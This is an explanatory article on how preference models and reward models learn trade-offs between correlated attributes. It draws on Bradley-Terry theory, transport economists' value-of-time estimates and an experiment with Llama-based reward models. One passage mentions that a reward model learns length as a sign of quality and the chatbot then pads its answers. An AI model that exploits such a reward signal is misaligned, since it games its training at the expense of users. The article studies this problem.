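# How models generalise human trade-offs learned from comparisons with correlated attributes

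## What a learned trade-off is, and why correlated attributes leave it undetermined

Preference learning infers what people value from the choices they make between options. A transport planner might ask travellers to choose between a faster journey and a cheaper one, and a company training a chatbot might ask workers which of two answers to the same question is better. A statistical model uses many such choices to estimate how much each property of an option matters, then predicts new choices. The method is popular because most people can pick the better of two answers far more easily than they can write a formula for a good one.

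An attribute is any property that may affect which option people prefer, such as price, speed, length, tone or truthfulness. Options usually differ in several attributes at once, so a model of preferences has to contain trade-offs, also called exchange rates. An exchange rate is the amount of one attribute that makes up for a loss of another. These rates are hard to learn when attributes rise and fall together in the training data. If the more thorough answer is nearly always the clearer one too, the recorded choices show that people like the combination, but contain very little information about how much clarity they would give up for thoroughness. The fitting procedure still produces an exchange rate, but it can be badly wrong, and the usual accuracy figures may not reveal the error until the model is applied to options in which the two attributes no longer rise and fall together.

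### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records that a person, or a stand-in for one, preferred one of two options. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. OpenAI drew prompts from an existing collection, had existing models write several responses to each, and asked a human labeller to rank the responses. It then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers can also supply the judgements. Zhao also warns that if all the losing answers are obviously bad, the pairs may teach a model about format or refusals and very little about subtle truthfulness.

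The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score s and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

If the scores are equal, each option wins half the time. With a lead of one point, A wins 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points, 95%. The formula allows for people disagreeing with each other, or with themselves on another day, but treats all such disagreement as noise around a single scale.

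A reward model learns such scores from comparisons. For chatbots, it is normally a large language model that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all the pairs. This quantity depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes for the general case. In a chatbot's reward model, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a raw score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt.

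Developers then use the scores to change the chatbot, a step called preference optimisation. In the classical version, reinforcement learning raises the average score of the chatbot's answers while a penalty holds the chatbot near its starting behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It defines the score of an answer as

s = β × log(probability under the new chatbot / probability under the old one),

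where β is a constant that the developer sets, and puts that score straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhao derives one from the other. For the present question the difference matters little, because both routes fit the same kind of comparisons with the same likelihood, and what the comparisons fail to settle stays unsettled in either.

### Exchange rates as ratios of weights

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two attributes, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Write d₁ and d₂ for the differences between option A and option B on each attribute. The gap in scores is then w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

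P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂))).

This is a logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with attribute differences as the predictors and no intercept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces linear scores to Springall in 1973 and the logistic-regression view to Böckenholt in 1988. A modern reward model has no list of two attributes, but Zhu and colleagues analyse it as a weighted sum of the features in the network's last layer. In practice training changes those features as well, but this simplification lets the algebra of the two-attribute case carry over.

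An option that loses one unit of attribute 1 keeps its score if it gains w₁/w₂ units of attribute 2. This ratio, the exchange rate, is the only part of the weights that can be interpreted on its own. Li and Xu (2026) explain in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that multiplying all the weights and the noise in people's choices by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Large weights may therefore reflect either strong preferences or consistent judges.

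For example, people might judge answers on clarity (attribute 1) and thoroughness (attribute 2), with true weights of 0.25 and 0.75. A rival model has these weights reversed. Under the true weights, a third of a unit of thoroughness makes up for one lost unit of clarity, but under the rival's weights it takes three units, nine times as much.

When one answer is both clearer and more thorough, every model with positive weights ranks it first, whatever the exchange rate. The two models can therefore order a pair differently only when one answer is clearer and the other is more thorough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, illustrate the problem with d₁ and d₂ following a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero, variance one and correlation r. In this set-up, the pairs that can divide the models make up 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π of the total, which is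 half of all pairs at r = 0 and 14% at r = 0.9.

Even on those pairs the two models often agree, because one difference dwarfs the other. The exact share of disagreement follows from the correlation between the two models' score gaps. Their covariance is 0.375 + 0.625r and each has variance 0.625 + 0.375r, so the correlation is

c = (0.375 + 0.625r) / (0.625 + 0.375r),

and two normal variables with correlation c have opposite signs with probability arccos(c)/π. At r = 0.9 the models disagree on about 7% of pairs. At r = 0 the figure is 30%, and at r = −0.9 it is 73%.

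In a matched test, attributes are correlated as they were in training, while in a reversed test, attributes that rose together in training move in opposite directions. If people followed the true weights without error, the rival would score 93% on a matched test at r = 0.9 and 27% on a reversed test at r = −0.9. A careful developer might notice the seven-point shortfall on the matched test.

But people make errors, and this makes the matched test much weaker. If the labels come from the Bradley-Terry formula with the true weights, the true model correctly predicts 67.2% of the choices on the matched test, and the rival predicts 66.7%. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 11,000 test comparisons. On the reversed test, the true model predicts 60% and the rival 43%, so about a hundred comparisons would be enough.

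In practice, a ninefold error in an exchange rate could go unnoticed if it changes accuracy by only half a point, because accuracy can vary that much between models that differ only in their random seeds. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of 25 such reward models. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, average accuracy on held-out comparisons was between 67% and 69%, depending on model size, and the standard deviation within a set was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

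### When more data helps and when it does not

Suppose the correlation is perfect, so that d₁ = d₂ in every pair. The score gap is then (w₁ + w₂)d₁, which depends on the weights only through their sum. The true model and the rival both have weights that sum to one, so they assign the same probability to every choice. No number of such comparisons can single out one set of weights, which statisticians call a failure of identification.

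Li and Xu give the exact condition for linear scores. A matrix built from the attribute differences in the questionnaire must be positive definite, which means that the comparisons must vary in every direction in which the weights could vary. One of their examples meets this condition with only two comparisons among four options, whose attribute values are (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0). Comparing (0,0) with (1,1), however many times, reveals only the sum of the two weights, and comparing (0,1) with (1,0) reveals only their difference. Together the two comparisons determine both weights, although they have no option in common.

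When the correlation r between attributes is strong but not perfect, the weights are identified, and the estimates converge on them with enough data. A stronger correlation requires more data because, in a large sample, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), called the variance inflation factor. This factor is 5.3 at r = 0.9 and about 50 at r = 0.99.

This factor understates how much correlation harms the estimate of the trade-off, because when the estimated weight for clarity is too high, the one for thoroughness tends to be too low. The variance of the sum w₁ + w₂ is proportional to 1/(1 + r), so correlation makes the sum easier to estimate, but the variance of the difference w₁ − w₂ is proportional to 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.9 the difference has 19 times the variance of the sum, and the difference is what separates the true model from its rival.

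| Correlation r in training | Pairs the two models order differently | Variance of each weight, relative to r = 0 | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 on w₁ − w₂ (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 1.6 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 5.3 | 8,000 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 0% | unbounded | no number suffices |

The last column is a lower bound because it assumes that each choice is close to a coin toss, which is when a choice carries the most information about the weights. Two attributes are also a very easy case. A language model's last layer has thousands of features, and many combinations of them may hardly vary in the training pairs.

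The same problem appears in the general theory. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error of the fitted weights shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but they weight the error by the covariance of the feature differences. An error in a direction where the data barely vary adds almost nothing to that measure, so it can remain large even when the bound is small. They also construct cases in which a system that always picks the option with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, whatever the number of comparisons. Their remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the scores of options that the data represent poorly. This limits the harm from a wrong exchange rate but does not correct the rate.

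Kobalczyk and van der Schaar express the requirement on the data as a condition from causal inference, usually called overlap. Every relevant combination of attribute values, for the prompt and for both answers, must have some chance of occurring. Ordinary data can easily come close to violating this condition. Complete answers tend to be long, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, and questions about work tend to draw formal replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat near-violations as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification, and they measured the resulting loss of accuracy in a language reward model.

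Overlap is a stronger requirement than Li and Xu's condition. If the score is a weighted sum, two well-chosen questions are enough, because the model can extrapolate to combinations missing from its training data. Without that assumption, the data have to include those combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accept that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. How much overlap a developer needs depends on how far the developer trusts the assumed form of the score.

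### Unclear weights, spurious weights and wrong shapes

So far both attributes have been valued attributes, ones that people care about in themselves. In Zhao's example, a labeller prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. We cannot tell from this label how much the labeller cared about caution, how much they cared about brevity, or how they would judge two longer answers. Both attributes deserve some weight, but how much each should have remains open.

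A spurious attribute predicts preference in the training data even though people do not care about it, so its correct weight is zero. In Zhao's example, labellers reject terse answers for omitting qualifications, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the chatbot then learns to pad its answers. If people care only about thoroughness, the correct weights on length and thoroughness are (0, 1). A model that learns (0.5, 0.5) instead ranks 7% of pairs differently from people when the two attributes correlate at r = 0.9, and 43% when r = −0.9.

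A matched test cannot distinguish these faults, although they need opposite repairs. Pushing an attribute's weight to zero is right if the attribute is spurious but harmful if people value it. We cannot tell which is the case from the correlations, because it depends on what people want. Length is hard to classify because some readers do value brevity.

A model can also include the right attributes but get the shape of their effects wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, where an answer can be too long or too short, and the best level is more concise for a summary than for a piece of creative writing. If all the training answers lie on one side of the best level, a straight line fits them tolerably but gives ever higher scores to shorter (or longer) answers beyond it. This error can occur even with a single attribute. When effects are curved, the exchange rate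 between two attributes is a ratio of slopes, which changes with the amount of each attribute that an answer already has. One repair, covered by Li and Xu's framework, is to divide an attribute's range into segments and give each its own weight, but every segment then needs comparisons that help determine its weight.

### What settles the question when the data do not

When the comparisons do not determine the weights, the result of training can depend on the weights it starts from. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that make the recorded choices more probable. When the attributes are perfectly correlated, so that d₁ = d₂ in every pair, each step adds the same amount to both weights, so the gap between them stays the same. The comparisons determine the sum of the weights, but the exchange rate depends on the starting point. Training that starts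 from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training that starts from (0.5, 0) ends at (0.75, 0.25), which is the rival model.

Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, has a similar effect. The usual penalty on squared weights selects (0.5, 0.5) here from any starting point. The resulting one-to-one exchange rate comes from the penalty, not from people's preferences. If the correlation is 0.9 instead of 1, the data pull the difference between the weights towards its true value, but near the solution this pull is about 19 times weaker than the pull on their sum, so the difference stays close to its starting value if training stops early.

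Suppose only a dozen comparisons set clarity against thoroughness, and by luck the more thorough answer won all twelve. The likelihood may then keep rising as the weights grow without limit, which is called separation. A regulariser gives a finite estimate that looks like any other, but Li and Xu point out that the estimate's size in the direction of that growth depends mainly on how strong the regulariser is.

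What large neural networks learn also depends on things outside the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that language models from the same training pipeline, differing only in random seed, relied on particular shortcuts to very different degrees. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their seeds and made five reward models from each. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but when two with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time.

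The choice of base model can shift the result in a consistent direction. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings, and had them score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that size. Christian and colleagues did not vary how attributes were correlated in the comparisons, so their experiment cannot show that correlation is why the difference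 lasts.

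## Travel time and fare in transport economics

Transport economists have faced this problem since the 1960s, when they first estimated how much travellers would pay to save time. Governments use this value of travel time, measured in pounds or yen per hour, to judge whether a new road or a faster railway is worth its cost. Time savings make up around 80% of the predicted benefits of a new transport project in Britain, according to estimates cited in *Deriving transport appraisal values from emerging revealed preference data* (Tsoleridis, Choudhury and Hess, 2022), so an error in the value of travel time can change which projects a country builds.

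### Why real trips leave the value of time uncertain

When the score of a journey is a weighted sum, the value of time is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. Economists would naturally estimate both weights from records of real trips, called revealed preference data, because the travellers actually spent the money and time. But time and cost are correlated in these records. Longer trips take more time and cost more, and on a given route the faster service usually has the higher fare.

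Suppose that a train always costs 1,000 yen more than the bus for each hour it saves, so saving half an hour costs 500 yen and saving three hours costs 3,000 yen. If a model gives weight a to each hour saved and weight b to each extra 1,000 yen, it scores the train above the bus by (a − b) times the hours saved, so the choices can determine only a − b. If this difference is 0.2, the weights could be 2.2 and 2, which makes an hour worth 1,100 yen, or 0.25 and 0.05, which makes it worth 5,000 yen. Even an unlimited number of such trips would show only that an hour is worth more than 1,000 yen.

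Real trips are less regular than this, so a model can estimate the ratio if it has enough of them. But the correlation inflates the variance of both weights, and dividing one uncertain weight by the other adds further uncertainty. Suppose the time weight is 0.45 per hour and the cost weight is 0.3 per 1,000 yen, so that an hour is worth 1,500 yen. If the cost weight has a standard error of 0.1, two standard errors either side gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Even if we knew the time weight exactly, the value of an hour could then be anywhere between 900 and 4,500 yen. With a standard error above 0.15, the range for the cost weight includes zero and the value of time has no upper limit.

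One statistical remedy is ridge regression, which adds the penalty on squared weights described earlier. De Grange, Fariña and Ortuzar (2015), in *Dealing with collinearity in travel time valuation*, tested it on simulated choices, where they knew the true value of time. The penalty reduced the variance and mean squared error of the estimated value. It also reduced the bias, which is surprising because a penalty normally increases bias while lowering variance. They attribute this to a geometric property of the ratio. On a large sample of bus and train trips between cities in southern Chile, the variance fell by nearly 50%.

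The simulations are better evidence than the Chilean estimates, because nobody knows the true value of time in Chile and a stable estimate can still be wrong. If the train always charges 1,000 yen per hour saved, the penalty alone determines the ratio of the time and fare weights, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change the estimated value of time.

### Asking about journeys that nobody has taken

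Surveys can break the correlation because the researcher sets the times and fares. Economists call the answers stated preference data. In the simplest design, a journey takes two or three hours and costs 2,000 or 4,000 yen, and each of the four combinations appears equally often. Time and cost are then uncorrelated, so the design is called orthogonal. Market researchers use the same method, called conjoint analysis, to find out how much customers would pay for product features such as a brand or an extra pizza topping.

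A survey has a second advantage. Biswas, Bhat and Pinjari point out in *The use of pooled RP-SP choice data to simultaneously identify alternative attributes* that real choices can depend on attributes the analyst never measured. If slow trains are also crowded, for example, travellers who avoid crowds will appear to care more about time than they do. Even travel time is uncertain in real data, because the analyst rarely knows how long the traveller expected each option to take. In a survey, the analyst knows what travel times the respondent was given.

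Britain carried out its first major survey using invented trips in 1984, and its official values of travel time have come from such surveys for decades. The most recent national studies in Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany also relied on them, with a few real trips as reference points for the invented ones.

Survey respondents neither pay the fare nor arrive late, and Tsoleridis and colleagues review several ways this can distort their answers. Respondents may want to look sensible to the interviewer, or may exaggerate their dislike of paying in order to discourage the government from introducing a road toll. A driver who would pay to avoid missing a meeting may readily choose the longer free route in a survey.

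Two meta-analyses found that surveys give lower values of travel time than real choices do, although one might expect people to spend hypothetical money more freely. Some of this gap could come from faults in the real data. A traveller with no practical alternative to an expensive train appears in the records as someone who chose to pay for speed, which raises the estimated value. We therefore cannot tell from the gap alone which method is more accurate.

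### Fitting real and hypothetical choices together

Since the two kinds of data have different faults, an analyst can try to take the trade-offs from the survey and everything else from the real trips. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, set out how to do this. They give each option one of two scores:

real trip: s = βx + αw

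hypothetical trip: s = βx + γz

Here x contains the attributes that matter in both settings, such as time and cost, and both equations use the same weights β. The term αw covers influences that appear only in real choices, while γz covers services that do not exist yet and biases specific to the survey.

People may also choose more consistently in one setting than in the other, so the model multiplies the hypothetical scores by a scale µ before turning them into probabilities. If survey answers are noisier than real choices, µ lies between 0 and 1. Without this scale, careless answers could look like weak preferences. *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices* (Louviere and Meyer, 2012) describes experiments with a separate model for each person, in which differences in consistency explained about a fifth of the variation between people in their weights on airfares and on pizza prices.

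The joint estimate maximises the sum of the two log-likelihoods, one for each kind of data. An analyst with ordinary software can get close to it in three steps:

1. Fit the survey choices alone. This gives the product µβ, from which the analyst computes a combined time-and-cost score for every option in the real data.
2. Fit the real choices with that combined score as a single variable. Its coefficient estimates 1/µ. The real trips thus set the scale and the other terms, while the trade-offs still come from the survey.
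3. Multiply the survey attributes by the estimated µ, pool the two datasets and fit all the weights again.

Suppose that hours saved and extra fare correlate at 0.9 in the real trips, and that a survey in which the two are uncorrelated supplies the same number of choices, with the same spread and noise. Adding the survey cuts the variance of the least precisely estimated combination of the time and fare weights to one eleventh, whereas doubling the number of real trips would only halve it.

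Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a corridor where the train took two to three hours and the bus or car four to six. The rail operator ran 26 trains a day, four of them with high-grade carriages, and wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by upgrading more. The researchers surveyed passengers on all three modes and asked each to rank train, bus and car under hypothetical changes. When fitting the models, they left out passengers who had no alternative to their chosen mode. The survey model used only the answers of bus and car passengers.

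| | Real trips | Hypothetical trips | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 255 | 434 | 689 |
| Time on the main leg, business trips (per hour) | −0.458 (−1.7) | −0.370 (−0.6) | −0.270 (−1.4) |
| Time to and from the station, business trips (per hour) | −0.973 (−1.8) | 0.232 (0.3) | −0.143 (−0.5) |
| Cost (per 1,000 yen) | −0.402 (−5.5) | −0.336 (−4.7) | −0.294 (−4.3) |
| Adjustment to the cost weight for business trips | 0.102 (0.7) | −0.551 (−1.2) | −0.187 (−1.6) |
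| More high-grade trains | not applicable | 0.702 (3.1) | 0.520 (2.4) |
| Implied value of an hour, business trips | about 1,500 yen | about 400 yen | about 560 yen |

The numbers in brackets are t-statistics, the estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, a weight differs clearly from zero when its t-statistic is beyond about 2 in either direction, and none of the time weights meets this threshold. In the real-trip model, the uncertainty in the time weight alone is consistent with a value of time from slightly below zero to about 3,300 yen an hour.

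Most of the gap between 1,500 and 400 yen comes from the cost weight, by which the time weight is divided. The time weights are fairly similar, but the cost weight for business trips is 0.300 in one model and 0.887 in the other, because of adjustments that the data barely determine. Dividing by the unadjusted cost weight instead gives about 1,140 yen for the real trips and about 1,100 for the hypothetical ones. Refitting the models without the adjustment would change these figures somewhat, but a nearly fourfold disagreement should not depend on a term that is so poorly estimated.

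The survey was also poorly suited to measuring this trade-off. Its scenarios improved access to the bus terminal, added high-grade trains or cut the train's time by 10% (about 12 to 18 minutes), but none changed a fare, so the hypothetical choices kept most of the correlation found in the real trips. The researchers did vary the frequency of high-grade carriages, so the choices were far more informative about their effect, which is the only new one the researchers estimated clearly.

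The published log-likelihoods allow a test of the assumption that real and hypothetical choices share the same weights. Fitting the two datasets separately gives a total log-likelihood of −420.43, against −427.59 for the joint model, which has three fewer parameters. Twice the difference is 14.3, and a value this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the assumption held. The test treats repeated answers from one person as independent, so it overstates the evidence. The survey model also excluded rail passengers, so the weights may differ because the two datasets cover different people. Even so, the results give little support to the assumption of shared trade-offs, on which the method depends.

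A check against current ridership could not have revealed this. The joint model predicts that trains carry 73.5% of trips, close to the observed 73.6%, but Morikawa and colleagues note that the constants for each mode make the totals match. The model would therefore have passed this check with any value of time. Forecasts for new conditions, however, depend on the weights. More high-grade trains would add 3.9 percentage points to rail's share, while the 10% cut in travel time would add only 0.2.

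More recent work still relies on shared weights. Biswas and colleagues use pooled data on commuting in Bengaluru to infer the travel times people had in mind when they made real choices, so they must assume that each person gives time the same weight in the survey as on the road. If people were less sensitive to time in the survey, the difference would appear as errors in the inferred travel times.

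### Tracking real trips by phone

Cheap location data have revived interest in studying real choices. Tsoleridis and colleagues used two-week travel diaries from a smartphone app, whose users confirmed the purpose and mode of each trip. After cleaning, the data covered 12,524 trips by 540 people in Yorkshire. They took travel times for the chosen and unchosen modes from Google's route planner and calculated the costs themselves. They then applied the weights estimated from these trips to trips outside London in England's national travel survey, and compared the resulting values of time with the official ones.

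With all distances combined, the two sets of estimates are close. Commuters' time was valued at £12.90 an hour using phone tracking and £11.69 using the official survey, and for other non-business trips the figures were £5.40 and £5.34. Tsoleridis and colleagues treat this as support for both methods, but the support is fairly weak because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for business trips by car, for example, runs from £9.94 to £27.40. For trips under 20 miles, where the tracking data are densest, the tracking estimates are 24% to 30% higher than the official ones, which is the direction earlier comparisons suggest.

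The two methods give very different values for long trips. For commutes of 100 miles or more, the tracked value is £75.57 an hour and the official one is £12.67. For business trips by rail over the same distance, the values are £187.96 and £30.23 respectively. One explanation Tsoleridis and colleagues consider is that survey respondents find long imaginary journeys hard to picture. They also warn that their data included few long trips. The average trip used to fit the model was 2.4 miles and the longest was 61, so the values above 100 miles are extrapolations.

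The model's form determines how the extrapolated value of time changes with trip length and cost. Its score depends on the logarithm of cost, so an extra pound matters less on an expensive trip. For rail, the score is linear in time, so if a fare rises tenfold, the implied value of an hour also rises tenfold, regardless of long-distance passengers' actual preferences. For cars, each extra minute matters less on a longer trip, and a trip with ten times the time and cost has about four times the implied value per hour. People probably do value time more on long journeys, but these data cannot show how much more.

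Phone tracking measures journeys more accurately than a paper diary, but it does not remove the correlation between travel time and cost. The researchers calculated bus and train fares from distance, so longer trips necessarily cost more. The variety of modes and trips helped to separate time from cost, and the assumed curves may have helped too.

### When the trade-off changes with the options

All these methods assume that travellers apply one set of weights to whatever options they face. Psychologists and market researchers have long doubted this. A person who weighs every attribute follows a compensatory rule, in which a low enough fare can make up for any delay. Many people facing a long list of options use non-compensatory rules instead. They might reject every train that takes over three hours, however cheap, and then compare the rest.

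Such a rule can look like a weighted sum for a long time. Suppose someone accepts a train only if it is both fast enough and cheap enough, and their limits vary from day to day. Louviere and Meyer show that the chance of acceptance is then the chance that the train is fast enough multiplied by the chance that it is cheap enough. A train with a 20% chance of passing on each attribute has a 4% chance overall, one with 50% on each has 25%, and one with 80% on each has 64%. Any weighted sum with positive weights ranks these three trains correctly.

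When the attributes conflict, one train might have a 90% chance of passing on speed and 10% on price, another 10% and 90%, and a third 50% on both. The first two would be acceptable 9% of the time and the third 25% of the time. No weighted sum can rank the third train first, because its score is always halfway between the other two.

The literature on linear choice models is mostly reassuring, except when attributes are negatively correlated. Louviere and Meyer write that if more of each attribute is always better, a linear model will mimic many non-compensatory rules unless the attributes are as negatively correlated as they can be, so that every option that is better in one respect is worse in another. They cite, among other work, *When Choice Models Fail*, which Meyer wrote with Eric Johnson and Sanjoy Ghose in 1989. A model fitted where good attributes go together can therefore predict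 well there for the wrong reason and fail when people must give up one to get the other.

A model can predict choices well even when its weights don't describe how anyone trades off attributes. Louviere and Meyer invented 15 customers with fixed rules, such as accepting a pizza only if it is cheap and has a thin crust. Each customer judged all 16 combinations of four attributes. A simple logistic model explained 73% of the variation in how many customers accepted each pizza, and its weights had sensible signs. The model implied that customers traded price against toppings at a constant rate, but none of them did. Correlation between attributes did not cause this mismatch, because the design was orthogonal.

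Johnson and Meyer (1984) found a similar result with real people in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*. They had participants choose apartments from sets of different sizes and studied how the participants decided. The fitted weights changed with the size of the set, as the researchers had predicted. But the expected fall in predictive accuracy did not occur, so the change in weights could not be detected from accuracy.

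The correlation between attributes may change how people decide. Louviere and Meyer cite Payne, Bettman and Johnson for the view that people construct their decision rules in response to the options in front of them. Researchers in this tradition predict that people will make more trade-offs when attributes conflict, because shortcuts then lead to worse choices. If someone values two attributes equally but looks at only one, and the differences between options are normally distributed, they pick the better option 93% of the time when the attributes correlate at 0.9, 75% at zero and 57% at −0.9. This person could reasonably ignore the second attribute in the first case and start weighing it in the last. A model trained on the first set of choices would then assign the second attribute no value.

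Experiments with gambles suggest that people learn such correlations, though they don't respond exactly as predicted. In everyday life large prizes tend to be unlikely, so the size of a prize is a clue to its probability. *Exploiting Risk–Reward Structures* reports three studies in which 352 participants saw gambles whose prizes and probabilities were positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated, and learned which relationship held. In *How the Mind Exploits Risk-Reward Structures in Decisions under Risk*, participants first saw many gambles with one of these relationships, then chose quickly between new gambles while a camera tracked their eyes. Those who had seen correlated gambles often looked mainly at one attribute, and did about as well as people who weighed both.

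The shortcut worsened choices more in a later experiment, reported in *Do people exploit risk–reward structures to simplify information processing in risky choice*. When the instructions stressed making the best choice, people who had seen negatively correlated gambles decided faster than the other groups and departed further from the choice with the highest average payout. These experiments changed the correlation that people had learned beforehand, whereas the prediction that conflict makes people weigh more information concerns the options they currently face. Both could affect the same decision, perhaps in opposite directions, so the result may not contradict the prediction.

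There is also evidence against giving each option its own fixed score, as the Bradley-Terry model does. In *Conflict and the Stochastic-Dominance Principle of Decision Making*, people chose between two actions, one of which had at least as good a chance as the other of reaching any given payoff. They often chose the worse action when the two payoffs moved in opposite directions, but never when they moved together. The correlation was between the options' payoffs, not between attributes, but it changed choices in a way that separate scores cannot explain.

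If trade-offs shift like this, an orthogonal survey can estimate precisely how people weigh time and money when the two are unrelated, but travellers on a real route may weigh them differently. Similarly, if the correct answers in a reversed test come from weights estimated on other choices, a model can lose marks because people changed how they decide. The test needs fresh human choices between the conflicting options. If those choices imply a different exchange rate from the original ones, even a model that learned the original rate perfectly will get them wrong and will need training comparisons from the new setting.

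## Truthfulness and instruction-following in a controlled reward-model experiment

When people supply the labels, a model may do badly on options whose attributes conflict because it learned the wrong trade-off or because the people changed theirs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ruled out the second explanation by computing every preference from a fixed formula. They trained chatbot reward models on data in which two valued attributes, truthfulness and instruction-following, were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on pairs in which the two attributes conflicted.

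### Data and labels

The answers came from a public dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 then rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together and had to give a reason for each score. The rating guide runs from 1 to 5, although Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the range as 0 to 5.

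The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that no writing style would always go with good answers. This helps against spurious attributes but does little to separate valued ones such as truthfulness and instruction-following, because a stronger model tends to be better at both. Across the whole dataset, the two attributes correlate at 0.63.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar scored each answer as

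r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following,

the same weights as in the earlier example of clarity and thoroughness. An answer that loses one point on instruction-following needs three more points on truthfulness to make up for it. The answer with the higher r won the comparison, and a coin toss settled ties.

The researchers drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, in which the differences in truthfulness and instruction-following correlated at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reward models received the text and the label but not the two ratings. Each model used a frozen copy of Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, to turn the text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A small neural network, trained with the usual Bradley-Terry likelihood, turned the embedding into a score. The researchers trained three versions on each set, with different random seeds, and kept the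 weights that did best on 2,000 further pairs with the same correlation. Neither the training nor the selection favoured models that handled conflicts well.

The experiment then tested each model on two sets of 15,000 unseen pairs. The matched set had the same correlation as the training set. In every pair of the reversed set, one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

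### Accuracy on matched and conflicting pairs

| Correlation in training | Matched test | Reversed test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

The reported margins of error are 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the trend is clear. But the gap is already 4.8 points when the training attributes are uncorrelated, so correlation can account for at most the other 5 points of the final gap.

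The gap is also hard to interpret because the matched test contains fewer conflicting pairs in each successive row. The reversed test is built the same way every time, so the fall in its accuracy, from 64.5% to 57.8%, is a cleaner estimate of the effect of the training data. This 6.7-point fall is about four times the fall on the matched test, the only test most developers would run.

The 0.6 row is closest to ordinary use of UltraFeedback, where the natural correlation is 0.63. The match is approximate because the 0.63 appears to be measured on the scores of single answers, while the 0.6 is measured on differences within pairs.

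Conflicting pairs are harder for any model because their score gaps are smaller. An answer that leads by one point on both attributes scores one point higher, but an answer that leads by one point on instruction-following and trails by one on truthfulness scores only half a point higher. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify two factors that determine how efficiently a model learns from comparisons: the size of these gaps and how well the comparisons connect the options to each other. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sorts UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between their ratings. In one of the pairs with the largest gaps, the prompt asks for the reply "OK", and one answer complied while the other offered help instead. The pairs with the smallest gaps are more subtle or ambiguous.

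A rough calculation suggests that small score gaps could explain the whole difference in the first row. Suppose a model has learned the right weights but misjudges each score gap, with random errors large enough to lower its accuracy on uncorrelated pairs to 69.3%. If the attribute differences are normally distributed, this model would get 64.7% of conflicting pairs right, close to the observed 64.5%. The match is partly luck, because the real ratings are coarse and include ties, but it shows that the 4.8-point gap is not evidence that the model learned the wrong exchange rate.

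Errors in GPT-4's ratings probably make the reversed test even harder. The two attributes usually agree, so some pairs appear to conflict only because GPT-4 misjudged an answer. Rating errors are therefore more common among conflicting pairs, and a reward model that judged those answers correctly could be marked wrong.

### What the models may have learned instead

According to the paper's appendix, the loss occurs because the training data contains few conflicting pairs, and only those pairs can distinguish the right weights from the wrong ones. At a training correlation of 0.9, there are so few that a handful of unusual ones can shift the fitted weights.

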